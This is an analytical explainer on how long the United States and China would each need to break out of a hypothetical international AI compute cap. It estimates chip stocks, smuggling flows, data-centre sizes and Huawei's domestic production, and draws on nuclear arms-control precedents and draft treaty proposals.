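# Asymmetric AI breakout capacity between the United States and China

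## What is breakout under a shared AI compute cap, and why would it differ between the two countries?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that countries may use to build artificial intelligence. It can apply to the size of AI training runs, the stock of AI chips a country holds, or both. Breakout means leaving or violating such a cap to build a more capable AI system than it allows. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until a stated endpoint, such as a finished model at a given level of capability. As of December 2026, the United States and China have no such cap, but researchers have drafted several. Each draft raises the practical problem of how long one government would have to notice and react if the other decided to break out. That time probably depends on which country breaks out, because the two have different chips, factories and power grids, and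 different control over their companies.

### What a compute cap limits

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on huge amounts of data. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic, so developers can measure it by counting floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to enforce a pause, treats the total FLOP used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do.

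*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that limits training compute, although governments would presumably prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly. It explains that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance and an inspector can check the estimate. Compute is also easier to monitor because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide given their size and power draw. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, likewise names computing power as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

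An AI chip combines several parts in one package. The processor, or logic chip, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Advanced packaging joins the two. Very few firms can do each step. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration is a large part of why a cap looks feasible. It also means that a country with plenty of processors can still be unable to build AI chips because it lacks the memory.

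Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses H100-equivalents (H100e), which express any AI chip's processing performance as a number of Nvidia H100s. One H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. H100e measures a country's computing speed, while FLOP counts the total operations a job takes. At half its rated speed, one H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. H100e excludes memory and networking, which matter less than raw speed but also affect training speed, so two countries with the same H100e might not train equally fast.

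### Breakout in nuclear arms control

Concern about breakout is older than AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. It also barred them from developing or testing sea-, air-, space- and mobile land-based components. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* explains that these were banned because they might provide the base for a nationwide defence. The treaty therefore limited each country's head start on building such a defence, as well as the defence itself.

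Breakout time is best known from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), that time depends on a country's enrichment capacity and on the amount and purity of the uranium it starts with. The agreement restricted all of these. For instance, it limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, while weapons use uranium enriched to roughly 90 percent. Under these restrictions, Iran's breakout time would be at least one year for at least ten years.

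Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on the US National Security Council, wrote that the aim of a one-year breakout time was to leave enough time to organise an international response. Levite (2021), in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, similarly argues that a year would have given diplomacy an adequate chance, and that three months would give it much less. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

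In the comparison with AI, chips correspond to centrifuges and training FLOP to enrichment work, but the analogy is imperfect. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb takes, but nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI system, so any estimate of AI breakout time depends on a chosen endpoint. The one-year figure also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government long thought a covert route more likely. Finally, only Iran was under those limits, whereas either country could break out of a shared cap, so there are two breakout times to estimate, and each country has to worry about the other's.

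### The arithmetic of breakout time

For an AI training run, a basic estimate looks like this:

> breakout time = preparation time + training FLOP ÷ (chips assigned × rated FLOP per second × share of rated speed achieved)

Preparation covers everything between the order and the first day of training, such as taking chips away from paying customers, assembling data and getting the right engineers into place. The last factor accounts for large clusters running below their rated speed, because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, and some chips fail.

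Scher and colleagues use the training part of this calculation to set their limits. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, assuming they use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the 16-bit rated speed, and achieve half of that doubled speed. At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers an American national project with 27 million H100e and calculates that they would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than those chips could do in 16-bit arithmetic even at full rated speed, so the calculation presumably assumes lower precision. Figures of this kind depend on the precision assumed, so it is worth checking.

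Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each want to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, each needs 60 days to prepare, and each runs its chips at half their rated 16-bit speed. The first country has a million H100e, so training takes 23 days and the whole breakout takes 83. The second has 100,000 H100e, so training takes 234 days and the breakout takes 294. Ten times the chips makes the first country only about three and a half times as fast, because preparation still takes 60 days. With ten million chips, it would still need 62 days. Past some point, more hardware saves almost no time, and the length of the breakout depends mainly on how quickly a government can get its companies to move.

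The other side has to detect a violation within its response window, which is the breakout time minus the time it needs to put its response into effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, defines the window in much the same way and traces the idea to nuclear arms control. A US assessment of the START treaty, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

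Unequal breakout times put the slower country at a disadvantage both when it attempts a breakout and when it responds to one. Suppose, in the hypothetical example, that each country responds to a breakout only by training a matching model. The country with a million chips could discover its rival's attempt as late as day 211 and still finish at the same time. The country with 100,000 chips would finish after its rival even if it discovered the attempt on the first day, so it would need another kind of response, such as sanctions or disabling the other country's data centres.

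The formula needs extra terms when the chips are not already installed and running. Someone may have to make them, find power for them, or move them. Manufacturing changes the shape of the sum. If a country starts with no chips, and every new chip joins the training run as it leaves the factory, the work done grows with the square of the time elapsed:

> training time = √(2 × training FLOP ÷ (chips made per second × rated FLOP per second × share of rated speed achieved))

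At 100,000 H100e a month, the 10^27 run from the invented case would take about four months, and halving that time would require four times the monthly output. These estimates are optimistic, since adding hardware to a run in progress is awkward. The extra delays can also overlap. A country can build power supplies while it makes chips, in which case only the slower job counts. US intelligence used the same reasoning for Iran. It allowed a year for the uranium and a year for the rest of the weapon, but estimated about one year in total because it assumed that Iran would do both at once.

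The training FLOP needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, a breakout that takes 234 days of training today would take 78 days if it started a year later on the same chips. This is why their draft restricts AI research as well as hardware.

### Three kinds of cap

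Which of these terms matters most depends on what the two countries agree to limit.

A limit on training runs lets companies keep their chips and use them to serve existing models, so a country breaks out by switching those chips to training. The size of the existing chip stock and the speed of the switch then determine how quickly it can break out. This gives the advantage to the country with more chips, which in 2026 is the United States. Breakout time also shrinks as chip stocks grow, even if nobody cheats. If stocks double every six months, as Gan assumes they would during a pause, the time needed for training falls to a quarter within a year, before counting algorithmic progress.

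An equal limit on chip stocks removes most of that advantage. The 1991 START treaty set this kind of limit for nuclear weapons, allowing each side at most 6,000 deployed warheads. With equal chip stocks, the training term is the same for both countries unless one gets more work out of each chip. The race then depends on who can add chips fastest, which requires factories and electricity, and on who has hidden some. Hidden chips are more valuable under a low limit. Concealing 50,000 H100e would add 50% to a permitted stock of 100,000, but only 0.5% to a stock of ten million.

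The strictest cap is a halt on hardware, which removes chips, stops their production, or both. Scher and colleagues suggest that if countries decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs for breakout. Breakout capacity would then depend mainly on the ability to recreate the industry, including the machines, the memory plants, and the people who know how to run them. A large chip stock in 2026 would count for little. A milder version stops production but keeps the chips. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, breakout times would lengthen gradually as the stock wore out. Either halt would be weakened by the know-how that remains. Levite pointed out that Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges could not be erased, and US officials expected that even a full return to the terms of the 2015 nuclear deal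 would leave the breakout time under a year.

### Two worked-out proposals

Two of the most detailed proposals for a cap come from American nonprofits. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted either as policy.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, is the stricter. It would:

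- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- ban further training of older models beyond 10^23 FLOP;
- put every cluster of chips above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days.

The United States and China would each have a veto on an executive council, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the monitored runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a threshold above which training runs are banned. The thresholds range from 10^24 FLOP, in MIRI's proposal, to 10^27 FLOP. Some models that predate the agreement already exceed MIRI's threshold, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

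A million H100e running at half speed would pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 34 minutes, so the time needed to cross the cap is a poor measure of breakout. A more useful measure is the time needed to train a model dangerous enough to matter, which may take far more compute than the cap allows.

MIRI's draft agreement lets existing chips keep running, so it constrains breakout mainly by limiting training runs. MIRI concedes that leaving the chips in place may make breakout times too short, but argues that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would probably be enough, and that scrapping the hardware would give up the benefits of safe AI. The draft also lets the council limit annual chip production, so that neither side can build up the capacity for a quick exit. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

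The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all but an estimated 1.5 percent of existing chips, and move those into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s until the pause, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. Rodriguez and Cox note in their summary of the plan that each country would still regulate its own companies.

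Plan A permits far more computing than MIRI's draft, and the chips that accumulate under audit would remain if the deal collapsed. In the discussion under the project's announcement, one participant preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of chips, and guessed that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Another thought that limits on data centres would fail once somebody published a much more efficient learning algorithm. A defender of the plan replied that it includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that the plan was worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen.

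## How large is each country's stock of AI chips, and what does the difference do to breakout time?

At the end of 2025 the United States had an estimated 5 to 14 times as much AI computing power as China. Most of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some sort chips by owner, others by the country where they are located or by who uses them, and only some include chips smuggled into China. A government planning a breakout would care about how many chips it could order onto a training run. Nobody has published that exact number, but the existing estimates can be combined to give a rough one.

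### What the estimates count

The newest national figures come from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Customs records can capture this because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news story on the data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so its lead was still growing. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models. An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), was based on individual AI supercomputers instead of trade and put the American share at about 75 percent and China's at 15.

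China's share looks much smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100e, so Chinese companies owned a little over one million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent, and Google alone had around 5 million H100e. The Chinese figure includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese customers bought openly, but excludes smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the output of China's smaller chipmakers.

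Aqib Zakaria tried to count everything for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter in April 2026:

| Source of China's computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
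| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

These numbers are closer to Epoch's than the headline totals make them look. Huawei made about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese chips in the table. With the legal imports, the sum is 1.16 million, which is Epoch's "just over 5 percent" of 20 million. Including the smaller Chinese chipmakers and the smuggled chips brings it to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent, close to the 10 percent in the customs data. The remaining million are in other countries. It is doubtful that China could use those in a breakout, and it would depend on who controls the data centres, so about 2 million H100e is a reasonable figure for what the Chinese government could physically reach at the end of 2025.

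A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimated the total from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance cameras and other uses of finished models need about 237,000 H100e working nonstop. If installed chips are busy 55 percent of the time, that work takes 431,000 H100e, and training takes about 128,000 more, for a minimum of about 558,000. To estimate the national stock, Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, in half-finished clusters or in reserve. Assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and 10 percent would give 5.6 million.

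The match between the two articles is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even though Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino's estimate depends mostly on a guessed multiplier of five. His estimate also covers chips that China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is abroad. A Chinese government speech that a reader posted under Zakaria's article may be a better check. It gave the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaFLOP per second. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, which the comment doesn't specify, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

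With 14 million H100e, the United States has a 14 to 1 lead over the chips Chinese companies openly own, 7 to 1 over what is probably in China, and 5 to 1 over everything Chinese companies can use. Other estimates fall in the same range. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses 9 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which compares chips in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, projects 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027, or 12 to 1 if Washington strictly enforces its controls on smuggling, remote access and chip sales. A good part of China's capacity therefore comes through channels the United States might be able to close.

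### How Epoch estimated smuggling

Smuggling is the main reason the stock inside China is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made separate estimates of the flow at the point where chips leave legitimate supply chains and at the point where they are sold in China.

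For the export end, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged diversions add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, and two cases account for most of that total. US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e.

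Epoch first discounted these allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the servers there. Epoch then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which adds most of the uncertainty. It guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about 25 percent of diverted chips have been detected, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. If 300,000 H100e had been detected, the true total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 3 million at 10 percent.

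For the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Dealers are relatively easy to count because selling the chips isn't illegal inside China and customers need to be able to find them. Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

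The estimate from the export end had a median of about 530,000 H100e, and the one from the Chinese end had a median of about 700,000. The two agree fairly well, although they use some of the same news stories and probably count some of the same chips. Epoch blended them, giving more weight to the export estimate because it includes specific quantities from court documents.

Epoch estimates that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories. Including smuggled chips, the stock in the country could be between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, and at the top of that range smugglers would have supplied more than half of it. The American total is much less uncertain because Epoch can work out most of it from chip companies' sales figures and the disclosures of a few large buyers, who have little reason to hide what they own.

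Smuggling probably continued on a large scale in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to up to 1.5 million chips. If all of them were from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, at about 2.5 H100e each, they would amount to 3.75 million H100e, well over Epoch's upper bound for the end of 2025. The real figure is probably lower, since some of the chips are older. The number of chips would also be about half as large if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads.

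Trade statistics also point to a large flow, but can't settle its size. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, and China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia, so many of those must be AI servers. They estimate the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion for 2026. If all of it were AI servers that reached China, it would buy about 600,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, nearly as much as Epoch's median estimate for all previous years combined.

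Smuggled chips also matter to a breakout out of proportion to their number, because smugglers prefer the best models, which Corvino thinks Chinese developers need for training. But Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and those that arrived a few hundred at a time may be hard to gather into one large cluster.

### The largest data centres

A country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to how many it has in one place, and a large training run works best when its chips are close together. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on each building, then calculated how much heat it could remove and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They assumed that Huawei had filled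 each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

The estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100e (90 percent range: 36,000 to 141,000). In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100e, 14 times Horinger's 81,000. This one American site had about as much computing power in late 2026 as all the chips that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. Horinger is still growing, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 H100e there by early 2028.

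### From chips to days

The formula for breakout time gives a figure in days for each country's stock. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100e and China has 2 million, and each government assigns a tenth of its stock to a single training run of 10^27 FLOP. Each H100e is rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run achieves 40 percent of that speed.

> United States: 10^27 ÷ (1,400,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days
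>
> China: 10^27 ÷ (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

That is roughly an H100's 16-bit speed. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve both times and leave the ratio at 7.

With 60 days of preparation added to each, the United States needs 81 days and China 205, so the ratio falls from 7 to about 2.5. China still finishes 124 days later, and the response window depends on days, not the ratio. If each side needed 90 days to carry out a response, the United States would have up to 115 days to notice a Chinese breakout, while China would be too late even if it noticed a US breakout immediately.

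The chosen endpoint matters at least as much as the stocks. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would take 100,000 H100e about 7 hours. Both countries have far more chips than that, so either could do it within a day once it was ready. With the same tenth of each stock and the same 60 days of preparation, other endpoints give:

| Training run | United States | China | Ratio |
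|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 60 days | 60 days | 1.0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 62 days | 74 days | 1.2 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 81 days | 205 days | 2.5 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 267 days | 1,507 days | 5.7 |

If a fairly small run is enough to produce a dangerous system, then, the American lead in chips is worth almost nothing as a head start. If it takes an enormous one, the lead is worth years. (Nobody would really train one model for four years on a fixed set of chips, so in the last row China's time would depend mainly on how many chips it could add along the way.)

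The uncertainty about smuggling makes the length of China's training run uncertain too. It would take 193 days with 1.5 million H100e and 103 days with 2.8 million, a difference of three months. An error of a million H100e in either direction would change the American time by less than two days, because the American stock is so much larger. American officials would therefore have a much vaguer idea of China's breakout time than Chinese officials would have of America's, at least from public evidence.

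The one-tenth share is also arbitrary, and the two governments might choose different shares. China could match the American run by assigning 70 percent of its chips, but that would leave only 30 percent for everyone else who uses them. If a breakout began inside a single company, the national ratio would not be the right comparison. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to 1, lower than the national ratio because American chips are spread over more developers.

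These stock figures are for the end of 2025 and will go out of date quickly. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, alone shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, as much as the entire Chinese stock in the example.

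Growth in chip stocks also shortens the delay between the two countries in reaching any fixed endpoint, even if the ratio of their stocks stays the same. If both stocks were 2.5 times as large, the run of 10^27 FLOP would take the United States 8 days and China 58. With 60 days of preparation, the totals would be 68 and 118 days, and the delay would fall from 124 days to 50.

### What the example leaves out

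The calculation assumes that the run works the first time, but large runs often don't. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Failures cause longer delays for the country with fewer chips. If a run had to restart from the beginning when it was halfway through, the United States would lose 10 days and China 72.

Developers also need computing power for experiments before a final run. If the experiments used as much as the run itself, the American time without preparation would rise to 41 days and the Chinese time to 289. Corvino estimated that all AI training in China used roughly 298 million H100e-hours a year, spread over more than twenty developers. At the speeds in the example, a single run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 694 million H100e-hours, more than twice as much.

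Two chips with the same H100e rating can also perform very differently, because the unit leaves out memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese-made chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If China achieved 20 percent of rated speed instead of 40, its run would take 289 days even without experiments.

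Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, since AI training is a parallel computing problem. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need fast links between them. Some of China's older Nvidia chips have slower links. The H800 has about the arithmetic speed of an H100 and counts as one H100e, but Nvidia cut its networking speed to comply with US export rules.

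The distance between data centers adds to China's disadvantage. The 200,000 H100e that the example assigns to China is two and a half times Horinger's capacity, so China would have to split the run between several of its largest sites, and connections between sites are slower than connections within one. Colossus 2 alone could supply about four-fifths of the American share. If each country had to use a single site, the same run would take about 26 days at Colossus 2 and almost a year at Horinger.

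## How quickly could China add chips it makes itself?

Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies manufacture. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million AI chips (880,000 H100e). At that rate, China could equip one large project from its own factories in a few weeks, but it would need more than a decade to match the computing power the United States had at the end of 2025. China may struggle to sustain that rate, because about two-fifths of the 2026 output depends on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

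### Processors

The newest of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the 950, has about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Its processor consists of two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas the previous model, the 910C, had two of about 665. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei reduced the size to get more working processors from each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints them.

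Many of the processors in the 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan. In 2024 Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million worth of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these processors in total, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs, and projected that they would run out by mid-2026.

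Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and costs more. SMIC fits about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist through 2030. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that fewer than half of SMIC's processors worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's on a similar process.

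Even so, SMIC could probably make far more AI processors than it does. Patel and colleagues estimated that its advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Ascend processors, SMIC could make tens of millions a year. But the same lines also make phone processors, and other AI chip designers want a share. Liang and Li (2026) consider this shortage of capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. SMIC was running at 93.7 percent of capacity, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). A government preparing a breakout would therefore find few idle machines, though it could order SMIC to make fewer phone processors.

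### Memory

A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and China used to buy nearly all of it from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The United States announced controls on these sales on 2 December 2024 but gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those weeks. In total, China accumulated about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used up its share by the end of 2026.

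China's own supply depends mostly on CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT had produced small quantities of HBM3E, a fairly recent generation, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October 2026 it planned to begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds that CXMT's product performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent the month before, as memory costs rose.

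*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name but hadn't said who made it.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by selling two versions of the 950. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones, which CXMT can make in large quantities. The 950PR's memory supplies data only half as fast as the 910C's.

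### Packaging

China is relatively strong in packaging, the last step. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI treats memory, not packaging, as the limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch assumes that about 80 percent of packages work, and each failure wastes the processors and memory inside.

Packaging will probably matter more. Huawei plans to double performance in each of its next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028, but SMIC's process will improve transistor density by only about 20 percent over that period. Most of the gain would have to come from larger pieces of silicon or more pieces in each package, and both make failures more likely and more expensive.

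### Epoch's estimate for 2026

Memory was the bottleneck, so Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table splits Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e by source, counting a 950 as about 0.5 H100e and a 910C as about 0.8.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
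| Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch treated any monthly revenue above normal at two Samsung distributors as smuggled memory and converted it to gigabytes at $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. The total matches a press report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the 750,000 in the first row also come from Huawei's reported plans, so the match is only a partial check. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic given how little CXMT seemed to be making in the autumn. Without them, the total would be about 760,000 H100e.

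Over the same year, Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e. That is about four times as many chips, each with nearly seven times the computing power, so Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's output. (Nvidia relies on TSMC for its processors, so these aren't American factories.)

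### The forecast for 2028

Epoch also estimated what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, without foreign stockpiles, smuggling or slower memory. On that basis Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026, and each gigabyte of it supports 2.7 times as much computing power. By 2028 the first gap shrinks and the second grows:

> 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
>
> 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap narrows because CXMT is expanding from a very low base. Epoch uses a forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and assumes that more of each wafer will be usable. Meanwhile Nvidia will move to the much faster Rubin Ultra, made on TSMC's denser processes. Nvidia is also short of memory and may put less on each chip, which raises the computing power per gigabyte. Epoch assumes the Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes, compared with a terabyte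 in early reports, so the ninefold figure could change a lot before the chip ships.

Huawei could also pair less memory with each processor, but it would then need more processors, and SMIC might become the bottleneck.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be hardly more than its total for 2026, so two years of rapid growth at CXMT would do little more than replace the foreign memory and the slower substitutes. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, going from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output to 3.2 percent.

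### More optimistic forecasts

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could support production of over 5 million Huawei 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100e, if memory were no obstacle. That would have taken 40 million HBM stacks, which China didn't have. The entire foreign stockpile was a third of that. With memory from CXMT alone, they expected only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch's later figure for Chinese HBM. So the two forecasts mostly agree about the factories.

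Patel and colleagues did underestimate slower memory, which they dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Half of Huawei's estimated output in 2026 uses it.

Large-scale smuggling could raise output much further. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 11 million H100e if it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch considers that implausible.

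In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because it relies on guesses about an unreleased chip. If it is approximately right, Huawei would need only two or three days in 2030 to make 100,000 H100e.

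### Output as a breakout reserve

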